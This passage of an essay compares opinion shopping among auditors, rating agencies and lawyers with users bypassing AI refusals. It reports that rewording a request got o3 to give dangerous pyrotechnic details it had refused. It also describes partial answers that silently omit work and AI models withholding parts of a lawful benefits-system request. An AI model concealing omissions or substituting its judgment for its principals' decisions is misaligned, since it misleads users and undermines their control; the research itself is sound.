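An auditor who finds a problem can qualify the opinion, which means approving the accounts except for a stated point. An auditor who doubts the company will survive the near future gives a going-concern warning. Either outcome can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have good reason to look for a more accommodating auditor.

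Early research suggested that companies did not get better audit opinions by changing auditors. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that US companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But those that switched did not systematically move to audit firms that qualified fewer opinions, and limited evidence suggested that they were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) reported the same pattern in Hong Kong.

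This comparison is flawed because a company can benefit from switching auditors and still get an unfavourable opinion. Suppose a struggling company has an 80% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 60% chance if it switches. Most such companies that switch will still get an unfavourable opinion, even though switching lowered their risk. To find out whether shopping works, researchers need to know what would have happened if each company had made the opposite choice. Kireyev faced the same problem with chatbot users whose requests were refused.

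Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated these missing outcomes for British companies. The first step uses companies that switched and companies that stayed to predict unfavourable opinions from a company's finances, its size and its previous opinion. The prediction also allows each factor to matter more or less when the auditor is new. Every company then has two predicted chances, one for staying and one for switching, and the difference is what it could gain by shopping:

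gain from switching = chance of an unfavourable opinion if it stays − chance if it switches

The second step tests whether companies with more to gain from changing auditors were more likely to do so, and in Britain they were. When Lennox left out the companies that had kept their auditors, as earlier researchers had done, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to the United States, using 828 auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998 and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. A new auditor was less likely than the old one to give an unfavourable opinion if the company had just received one, but slightly more likely to do so if the company's last opinion was clean.

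| Dismissals | Number | Predicted change in the chance of an unfavourable opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching was predicted to help | 142 | −18.0 |
| Switching was not predicted to help | 686 | +1.7 |
| All | 828 | −1.7 |

The average over all dismissals is so small that a simple before-and-after comparison could easily miss it. Lennox concluded that opinion shopping motivated the 142 dismissals, or 17%. That figure may be too high, because it includes companies that switched auditors to save on fees if the new auditor happened to be more lenient. But the timing supports Lennox's interpretation. The suspected shoppers dismissed their auditors an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. Waiting longer let them better predict the old auditor's verdict and left the new auditor less time to find problems.

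### Lenient firms, offices and partners

A company can also shop by staying with an auditor it expects to be lenient. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study by Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang that looked at both kinds of shopping among about 3,560 US companies in financial distress. They counted a company as shopping if it kept or changed its auditor when their model predicted that doing so would help it avoid a going-concern warning.

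By this measure, 57% of the companies shopped. The figure is a poor measure of intent, because a company that keeps its auditor out of habit also counts if staying happened to be the better choice. The results for 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy are more informative, because these companies were in real danger. Among them, 45% of shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. Shopping therefore hid many failures from investors, though more than half of the bankrupt shoppers still got a warning.

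Only the shoppers that had switched auditors were more likely to have misstatements in their accounts. Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor has spent money getting to know the client and needs to keep the client for several years to earn that money back. The audit firms and offices that took on the most switching shoppers also did poorer work for their other clients. If the same happened with AI, a company that made its model refuse less to please customers who shop around would also make the model worse for customers who had never complained.

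*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm, whereas earlier research in China found that companies could shop successfully among partners. An AI customer does something like changing partners when it switches to a more compliant model from the same maker.

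### Two models of rating shopping

Issuers have paid for credit ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became badly inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue that the inflation came later because the securities being rated had grown more complex. Honest agencies will give a simple corporate bond nearly the same rating, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. A security backed by thousands of mortgages is much harder to assess, so honest agencies will disagree about it. In the example above, complexity increases σ, and the bias grows in proportion to σ.

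Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add agencies that may lie. In their model an agency examines an investment, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish that rating. An agency that sees a bad signal can still propose a good rating and collect the fee, but its reputation suffers if the investment defaults. It inflates the rating if

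fee > chance of default × value of the lost reputation

Rating agencies are therefore more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults are rare. Their fees also rise with the number of investors who take ratings at face value and will pay more for anything with a good rating.

Shopping does harm in this model even when the agencies tell the truth. Suppose half of all investments are good, and each agency's signal is right 80% of the time.

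| What the issuer publishes | Chance that the investment is good |
|---|---|
| A good rating from the only agency | 80% |
| Good ratings from both of two agencies | 94% |
| One good rating, hiding a bad one from the second agency | 50% |

A sophisticated investor who sees only one good rating in a market with two agencies guesses that the issuer is hiding a bad one. A trusting investor still believes the chance is 80% and pays too much. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of conditions, a market with two agencies works less well than a market with one, even though two ratings could give investors more information.

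An issuer can also change the product after a bad rating. In the model, it splits the investment into a riskier part, which it keeps, and a part just safe enough to earn a good rating, which it sells. Users who reword a refused request until an AI accepts it do something similar, although the issuer does make the part it sells safer.

### Fitch's growth and the quality of ratings

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of US corporate bonds until the late 1990s, when a smaller agency, Fitch, began to expand. Fitch's share rose from about 10% to roughly a third in a decade, and faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study the effect of competition. Where Fitch gained share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults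 and less closely related to the interest rates that bond investors demanded.

The higher ratings are more consistent with agencies becoming lenient to keep clients who now had an alternative than with issuers selecting favorable ratings. As Bolton and colleagues point out, Moody's and S&P rate virtually every rated corporate bond, so issuers have little opportunity to hide one agency's opinion.

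But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn checked for this in several ways, including by predicting Fitch's later share of each industry from its 1995 share. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question and found no evidence that competition inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, so the Fitch episode is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests.

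Results from other markets also vary. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn's earlier draft, mentions research that found the quality of insurers' ratings improved after S&P entered a market with one established agency. It also mentions that competition made stock analysts' forecasts less biased.

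Stock analysts earn money indirectly from investors who use their forecasts, whereas rating agencies depend on the issuers they rate. This fits the theory of Collina and colleagues, in which competition serves whoever chooses the adviser.

### Leniency towards valuable clients

Evidence that rating agencies catered to clients is stronger for complex securities. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) compares the market for securities backed by commercial mortgages to an auction. Each agency's "bid" is the standard a security must meet to get a top rating, and an agency with a lower standard is more likely to win the work.

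Bolton and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into safer and riskier layers. Rating agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models, usually in the issuer's favour. In the sample, 98.6% of the top-rated layers failed to meet the agencies' reported standard for that rating. Other researchers found that mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than those from small issuers, which suggests that agencies were most lenient towards their most valuable clients.

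Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports a similar pattern at Moody's. Between 2000 and 2008, complex securities were the company's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted more often than other products with the same ratings. The revenue may not have caused the lenient ratings, since these products were also new and hard to assess.

After a procedural mistake by the rating agency S&P, issuers of commercial mortgage securities shut it out of a large part of the market for more than a year. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same securities. S&P became more lenient than its rivals only after losing the business, and issuers then hired it for more deals. Its business recovered only partially, and the recovery could also have reflected fading memories of the mistake.

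The case suggests that leniency can help a rating agency win clients back. It can't show how much business an agency loses by being strict, because strictness was not why S&P lost this business. An AI maker that had lost customers over refusals could likewise retrain its model to object less. Outsiders would find that change harder to detect, because they would have no equivalent of a second agency's rating of the same security to compare it with.

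### Ratings that the public never sees

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. In a 2007 memo quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, the chief executive of Moody's complained that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends". Issuers want high ratings, and investors don't want the bonds they own downgraded.

US life insurers have a particular reason to prefer high ratings, because regulators require them to hold more capital against possible losses when their bonds appear riskier. Some bonds have private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to the paying investor. If such a rating is too high, the insurer can hold less capital, and its policyholders bear some of the extra risk without seeing the rating.

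In 2021 regulators changed the capital rules to discourage insurers from taking risks in search of higher returns. In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the insurers most affected moved towards privately rated bonds. These bonds paid more interest than others with the same rating, which suggests that they were riskier, and their ratings were inflated even compared with those of other bonds from the same issuer.

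*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk equal to three notches on the rating scale, roughly the distance from A to BBB. But much of this extra risk arises because the bonds are hard to sell quickly, rather than from hidden default risk. An agency that judged only default risk may therefore have been less lenient than the interest rates imply.

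Institutional Investor reports that Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School found that life insurers' privately rated holdings had grown from $46 billion to $481 billion. They estimated that insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital a year, just under 1% of those holdings. The rating agency KBRA questions the study's methods in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*, but KBRA sells ratings and so has an interest in the answer.

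Regulators are also concerned. Their own review found inconsistencies between agencies' private ratings (Alternative Credit Investor, *Insurers and private credit*, 2025). In September 2026, they proposed tighter solvency rules that include new checks on ratings (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026).

Private ratings resemble disempowering instructions more closely than ordinary bond ratings do, because policyholders, like benefits claimants, have no part in the transaction.

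### Rules against shopping

US companies must promptly report a change of auditor, along with any disagreements and unfavourable audit opinions from the previous two years. Share prices tend to fall when the report reveals a disagreement. Britain had no comparable rule at the time of Lennox's research, but Lennox found that companies shopped for auditors in both countries. Disclosure evidently did not end the practice in the United States, though it may have made it rarer.

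Audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audits, are another check. Lennox found that they approved 38% of the dismissals that looked like shopping and 65% of the others. But when a committee disapproved and the company dismissed the auditor anyway, the committee's independent members were more likely to leave. The data cover only dismissals that happened, so they can't show how many the committees prevented.

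Tougher supervision seems to have worked for a while. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created a national board to oversee auditors, which began work in 2003. Choi and colleagues found that shopping declined sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its earlier level. The study of government ratings found that regulatory pressure also made agencies less likely to inflate ratings for market share.

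Since 2016 the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some countries. An auditor that must eventually leave has less future income to protect by being lenient. But a company can usually still dismiss its auditor earlier, and each compulsory change is another chance to choose a lenient one. Compulsory changes also leave more companies with a new auditor, and such companies had the most misstatements in the study by Choi and colleagues. The companies in that study switched by choice, so compulsory changes may have milder effects.

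In 2008, New York Attorney General Andrew Cuomo reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers of certain mortgage securities would pay for the initial analysis whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues show that this removes an agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. To stop shopping, a regulator would also have to make agencies publish every rating that an issuer orders. Even then, issuers could ask agencies informally what rating to expect before ordering one. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to work carefully, so Bolton and colleagues want regulators to check its methods as well.

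Another approach is to help agencies that the issuer did not hire. Since 2010, US rules have required issuers of complex securities to let other agencies see the data they give the one they hired. A rival could then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one. Few have done so, probably because the work is expensive and nobody pays for it.

Assigning auditors and rating agencies would take the choice away from the companies that hire them. Congress considered assigning rating agencies for complex securities in 2010 and ordered a study, but US regulators never adopted the idea. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported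 more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone would achieve.

### Taking a refused instruction to another AI

Shopping among AI models is much cheaper than shopping among auditors. A company has to find a new auditor and pay part of the cost of teaching it the business, while the benefits manager can give the same instruction to another chatbot in a minute. The manager can also try the same model again, as many users in Kireyev's study did after a refusal. More providers also make it more likely that one of them will comply. Moving a complete claims system to a new supplier costs more, but the manager can find out which AI will comply before paying for the move.

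The search also leaves no public trace. Under US auditing standards, an incoming auditor should ask the outgoing one about disagreements with the client. But the second AI has no information about the first one's refusal unless the manager mentions it, and nobody notifies the council or the claimants.

Skreta and Veldkamp's point about complexity suggests that shopping among models will be especially rewarding for users with disempowering instructions. Most safety-trained models would refuse to help build a bomb. They are more likely to disagree about whether to help a city abolish appeals, since the request is lawful and the harm is gradual. However, models trained on similar data with similar methods may make similar judgments, which would reduce the gain from asking several.

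An audit opinion is valuable only because investors believe it, so a company that shops too openly risks paying for an opinion they don't believe. The benefits manager runs no such risk, because a claims system without appeals works equally well whichever AI built it and however many others refused. A refusal also does less harm than an unfavourable audit opinion. The manager loses only the time it takes to ask elsewhere, while a going-concern warning can frighten lenders even if the company hires a new auditor the following year.

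Auditors also share professional standards and can be sued for negligent work, which may be why more than half of the bankrupt companies that had shopped for auditors still got a warning. AI makers have no shared duty to question instructions to remove appeals, so leakage is probably higher for disempowering instructions than for audits, at least for work that many models can do.

The comparison with auditors is closer when someone else relies on the AI's judgment. Suppose the council will abolish appeals only if an AI estimates that few claimants would lose benefits wrongly. In fact, 10% of rejected claims would be wrongly rejected, and each AI's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the manager asks three AIs and shows the council only the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 8.3% on average, even though every AI answered honestly. The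 council could prevent this by choosing the AI itself or by requiring the manager to hand over every estimate.

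## Officials and firms that shop for legal advice

Clients shop for lawyers as well as auditors. A legal opinion is a lawyer's formal judgment on whether an action is lawful or what its legal effect will be. Without one, auditors may reject a transaction, and officials who fear prosecution may refuse to act. A lawyer who won't give the opinion can therefore hold up a whole plan, but an AI usually can't hold up a benefits office's plan to abolish appeals by refusing to help.

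Even so, determined clients have found ways around reluctant lawyers. The best-documented cases can't show how often this works, because plans that lawyers stop rarely lead to investigations.

### Lehman's English opinion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers often borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which it handed over securities for cash and took them back days later. Banks normally record repos as loans, but from about 2001 Lehman recorded some of them as sales. It called these deals Repo 105 because it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. Anton Valukas investigated the deals for the court that handled Lehman's bankruptcy (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010).

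Lehman wanted to report lower leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its own capital. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital has a ratio of 20. If it "sells" $10 billion of bonds for a week and uses the cash to repay other debts, the ratio falls to 18, even though the bank must soon buy the bonds back.

US accounting rules allowed this only if Lehman had legally sold the bonds, and auditors normally wanted a lawyer's opinion to prove it. Lehman could not find a US law firm that would provide one. It acknowledged in its accounting policy that lawyers "cannot provide a true sale opinion under U.S. law", which suggests that the refusals reflected a widely shared view of the law rather than one firm's scruples.

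Lehman turned to the London firm Linklaters, which gave an opinion in 2001 and later updated it. Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006) explains that under the standard contract, the borrower gets back equivalent securities rather than the ones it handed over. The borrower therefore keeps no ownership of the original securities, and English law treats the transfer as a sale. Linklaters limited the opinion to English law, assumed that no foreign law would affect it, and addressed it only to Lehman's London subsidiary. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, nobody has suggested that the firm acted contrary to UK law.

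Lehman's American units then sent their bonds to the London subsidiary, which carried out the Repo 105 deals for them. Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, knew that no US opinion was available and that American bonds were going through London, but told Valukas he had "never linked the issues" in his head.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals | Reported leverage | Leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
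| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as significant. The deals changed it by 1.7 to 1.9.

Lehman paid extra to get around the American lawyers. Repo 105 deals usually carried higher interest than ordinary repos and required at least 5% extra collateral, compared with the typical 2%. On $50 billion of bonds, the difference in collateral alone would have left Lehman with about $1.4 billion less cash. Managers paid willingly, and one wrote the day before a quarter ended, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

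The lack of a US legal opinion therefore made the practice more expensive but did not stop it. The lack of an opinion may have deterred other banks. By late 2007 Lehman's staff believed that no rival still used such deals, but Valukas did not verify whether rivals had ever used them.

Lehman also did not tell its investors or regulators about the deals, and its board did not know about them. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims against several executives for misleading reports, whether or not the accounting followed the rules. An English legal opinion could justify recording the deals as sales, but it could not justify hiding from investors that Lehman would have to buy the assets back within days.

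### The interrogation memos

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows. In spring 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a captured terrorism suspect. The methods included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Torture is a federal crime, so the agency first sought legal protection for its officers. *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, reconstructs what followed.

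On 13 July the CIA's lawyers asked for a promise that the Justice Department would not prosecute. Michael Chertoff, who led its Criminal Division, flatly refused. An FBI official said that the bureau would not take part in such interrogations even if they were legal. The State Department had no chance to object because officials kept it out of the discussions. Those officials later disagreed about who had decided to exclude it.

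The CIA already had a more helpful adviser in the Office of Legal Counsel, where John Yoo was drafting an opinion on the torture law. On 15 July Yoo still planned not to address whether the president's war powers, or defences such as necessity, could excuse torture. After a meeting at the White House the next day, he began adding sections on both. The Office of Professional Responsibility thought it likely that someone at the meeting had asked for them, perhaps because of Chertoff's refusal. Yoo recalled that he and his colleagues had noticed something missing. If the investigators were right, officials who couldn't get immunity from a prosecutor got arguments for a future defence from another office in the same department.

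Yoo approved six techniques by telephone on 24 July, but the CIA's counterterrorism staff refused to rely on an oral approval. They got written approval on 1 August, less than three weeks after Chertoff's refusal, in two memos from Jay Bybee, the head of the office. One memo defined severe physical pain as pain like that of organ failure or death, a standard that Yoo and a colleague had taken from laws on emergency health care. The CIA dropped one technique, mock burial, because it learned that including it would delay approval. Yoo later said that mock burial was clearly illegal.

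In June 2004 the *Washington Post* revealed the memo that defined torture. A week later Jack Goldsmith, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, decided to withdraw it, and the following day he submitted his resignation. Goldsmith had already withdrawn a similar memo written for the military, so the leak hastened the decision but was not its only cause.

The withdrawal changed the legal reasoning much more than it changed the interrogations. Goldsmith reapproved nine of the techniques in July, but not waterboarding. His successor, Daniel Levin, approved waterboarding for one prisoner in August, calling it a "close and difficult question", although interrogators reportedly never used it on that man. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, the next head of the office, concluded that 13 techniques, including waterboarding, were lawful.

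But the CIA now asked for written approval before using the techniques on new prisoners, and Levin attached conditions. A doctor and a psychologist had to attend each waterboarding session and could stop it. Levin had undergone waterboarding himself, and he was the first in the office to ask how interrogators kept prisoners awake for days. They did this by chaining prisoners in a standing position with their hands attached to the ceiling. Goldsmith's withdrawal led to closer supervision but did not end the programme.

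### Obama and the Libya deadline

The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, generally requires a president to end US involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The deadline for the air war in Libya was 20 May 2011. *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (Goldsmith, 2011), written after Goldsmith had left government, discusses how the administration continued the air war past that date.

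Caroline Krass, the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer, advised President Obama that the operation did involve hostilities, so he had to end it or scale it back. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, disagreed. Obama followed Bauer and Koh's advice and continued the mission unchanged.

Obama did not need to look for another adviser, because both advisers were already on his staff. Normally the Office of Legal Counsel collects the views of different departments and decides which is right. According to *War Counsel*, a critical account in Reason, Obama treated the office's view as one among several, although presidents rarely overrule it. Choosing the most favourable of several honest opinions introduces a bias, as it does with credit ratings.

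There is a good defence of what Obama did, since the Office of Legal Counsel advises the president, who is responsible for the decision and answers to voters for it. Lawyers can also be wrong, and a client who could never seek a second opinion would have to follow the most cautious one. Koh was not an obvious yes-man either, having called the leaked interrogation memo "blatantly wrong" in 2004, when he was dean of Yale Law School. The administration argued that US forces in Libya were not in sustained fighting or exchanging fire with the enemy, but they were bombing air defences and firing missiles from drones, which most people would call hostilities.

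The overruled lawyers did not delay the operation, but the press reported the disagreement within a month of the deadline. The administration set out its reasoning in a report to Congress on 15 June. Two weeks later, Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, defended this reasoning before a Senate committee, calling it "carefully limited to the facts of the present operation". That limit makes it harder for a later president to use Libya as a precedent for a larger war.

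Lehman's second opinion is much harder to defend than the one on Libya. The American lawyers would not give a favourable answer, the English lawyers answered a different question, and the people who relied on Lehman's accounts did not know about the deals. On Libya, both groups of lawyers considered the same law and the same facts, and Congress could read the winning argument and object. The 2002 approval falls between the two. The Office of Legal Counsel was the normal place to ask about the torture law, but officials kept its answer secret and excluded a department that might have disagreed.

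### The boat strikes of 2025

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats near Latin America that it said were smuggling drugs. By mid-November it had killed at least 80 people in 20 strikes. Accounts of the legal dispute come mainly from anonymous sources, so the evidence is weaker than for the earlier cases.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military*, citing NBC News, reports that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command warned in August that the boat strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and put service members at legal risk. The Independent identified the lawyer as Colonel Paul Meagher and reported that such operations typically go ahead on the basis of this lawyer's opinion, though higher officials can overrule it. The Office of Legal Counsel overruled Meagher.

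The administration had requested an opinion from that office in July, before Meagher's reported warning, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. Government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the classified opinion was meant to shield everyone in the chain of command from prosecution. A Pentagon spokesman denied that any Pentagon lawyers who knew of the strikes had raised concerns, The Daily Beast reported. Just Security, a legal website, points to conflicting accounts in the *Washington Post*. An official told the newspaper that no lawyer had dissented, but it also reported that lawyers who raised concerns had lost their posts.

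Officials and firms can also get around a reluctant lawyer by replacing him, which warns the lawyers who remain. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying that he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders (Defense One, 2025).

### What makes a refusal hard to bypass

A refusal is hardest to bypass when nobody else can give the approval. Chertoff's division controlled the promise not to prosecute, and the CIA never got one. The CIA bypassed him by asking a different office for a legal opinion. That office has a near-monopoly on authoritative legal advice to federal agencies, which strengthens its approvals as much as its refusals. After it gave its approval in 2002, doubts elsewhere in the government had little effect.

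AI models rarely have such a position, because users like the benefits manager can open another chatbot. Claude was in that position for a time, as the only model on the military's classified systems, until the Pentagon brought in others.

Written reasons help because other people can check them later. Goldsmith could find the flaws in Yoo's argument because it was written down, and Levin could compare the CIA's description of waterboarding with what interrogators had done. An AI usually gives reasons in writing too, but the manager who receives them doesn't have to show them to anyone. The reasons are also less settled than a lawyer's, since the same model may comply if the manager starts a new conversation.

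Publicity put pressure on the government in 2004 and 2011, while secrecy let Lehman continue until it collapsed. An AI's refusal normally stays private.

The CIA's staff insisted on a written opinion because they feared personal liability. But a favourable opinion can remove that fear for everyone who relies on it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research centre, argues that the interrogation memos worked as "get-out-of jail-free" cards and that a law passed in 2005 amounted to a pardon.

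The lawyers also escaped punishment. The Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but David Margolis, who reviewed the finding for the Justice Department, declined to adopt it in the department's *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010). Margolis did fear that Yoo's loyalty to his own ideology had clouded his judgment, according to Truthout.

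An AI has no licence to lose and cannot go to prison. The CIA's officers wanted a document that would protect them. The benefits manager only wants the AI to do the work and does not need its approval, because a lawful decision to abolish appeals exposes nobody to prosecution.

A city council could make an AI's refusal harder to ignore by requiring the benefits office to keep and publish the AI's written objections. Making the refusal final would be riskier because it would give a private company a veto over public policy, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. Publishing the objections would leave the decision with the council and let claimants know that the council had been warned.

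## Partial compliance and completions that preserve oversight

A reluctant adviser can also say yes with conditions, as Daniel Levin did when he approved waterboarding only if a doctor was present who could stop it. An AI can similarly use partial compliance, fulfilling part of a request and leaving out the part it judges harmful. In the benefits office, it could build the claims system but keep the appeals process. AI companies already train models to give partial answers, though mainly to requests about weapons, hacking and other recognised dangers.

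### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Older safety training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts to OpenAI's o3 model. Both asked for the same dangerous technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but the model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

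OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without operational details on restricted subjects, and refuses when it can't safely help even in part, with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then practises on further prompts, and other AI models score its replies:

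reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A reply gets a safety score of 1 if it follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it seriously violates the policy, and something in between if the violation is minor. It can get a high helpfulness score by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The two scores are multiplied, so a seriously harmful reply gets 0 however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply gets a low score.

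For disempowering instructions, judging the output works better than judging the request. The benefits manager has an ordinary motive and makes a lawful request, so the harm is visible only in the system the AI delivers. But the safety score depends on a written policy, and the policies Yuan and colleagues tested cover crime, erotic content, hate and private information. Unless OpenAI added a rule about removing people's ways to get decisions corrected, a claims system without appeals would get a safety score of 1 and the full reward.

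### Safer and more helpful replies

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which isolates the effect of safety training less well because those models differ in many other ways. An AI grader assessed replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

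| Human reviewers' verdict | Experimental model, refusal training | Experimental model, safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. According to the AI grader, the experimental model became safer mainly on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime.

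For malicious prompts in general, safe completions raised the experimental model's helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

Safe completions also made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model that has learned to leave out operational details will tend to reveal less even when it misjudges a request.

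Researchers have since developed the idea in different ways. *SAVeR²* (2026) includes a scoring guide that counts refusing an entire request as a fault when only part of it is unsafe. By that standard, an AI would be wrong to refuse the whole claims project because of the appeal step. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), hand-picked replies from a small model accept the legitimate part of a request, openly decline the risky part and suggest a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, keeping the refusal but making the reply more explanatory and constructive.

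### How people rated partial answers

OpenAI's reviewers judged replies to other people's requests. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues instead asked 480 people in the United States to imagine making each request themselves for a particular reason. For a request to recover deleted phone messages, one person's reason might be to rescue family photos and another's to expose someone's private conversations. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five styles. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

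| Style of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (average rating) | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance (change) | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Declining and suggesting related help (change) | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Refusal with a reason (change) | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
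| Flat refusal (change) | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance more than halved the negative reaction to a flat refusal on all five measures. But participants still preferred full compliance, even when imagining a malicious purpose. A partial answer lowered helpfulness by about 2.1 points with a malicious purpose and only 0.8 with a harmless one. This may be because general information is enough for many harmless purposes, while the malicious ones require the missing details. Though not malicious, the benefits manager wants exactly the part that the AI would leave out, and so may react more like the participants imagining a malicious purpose.

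Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models gave partial answers less often than they refused in other ways. Reward models, which score replies during training, may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues tested five, along with GPT-4o as a judge, and these often scored partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing. Training on such scores would teach a model to avoid partial compliance, even though users mind it less than other kinds of refusal.

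A serious limitation of these results is that partial compliance may have been popular partly because participants didn't notice it. The researchers told GPT-4o to make its partial answers seem cooperative while keeping them vague, and never to mention that anything was missing. Participants rated these answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, and thought the chatbot had mostly done what they asked.

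An AI that openly kept the appeals might be received less well. Declining and suggesting related help, the closest open style in the experiment, reduced the loss of helpfulness by only a quarter compared with a flat refusal. But those replies did none of the requested work, whereas the agency would receive most of a claims system. More encouragingly, in Pasch's study, replies that voiced an ethical concern and then did the task won about as often as ordinary ones. GPT-5 can also be open about what it leaves out. Asked about pyrotechnics, it told the user which details it would not give, then offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

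### The wording of refusals

An AI that says what it has left out also has to choose how to say it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for classifying such replies by whether the model did the task, what reason it gave for not doing it, and how it phrased the refusal. They applied the scheme to 16 models' responses to 200 harmful prompts.

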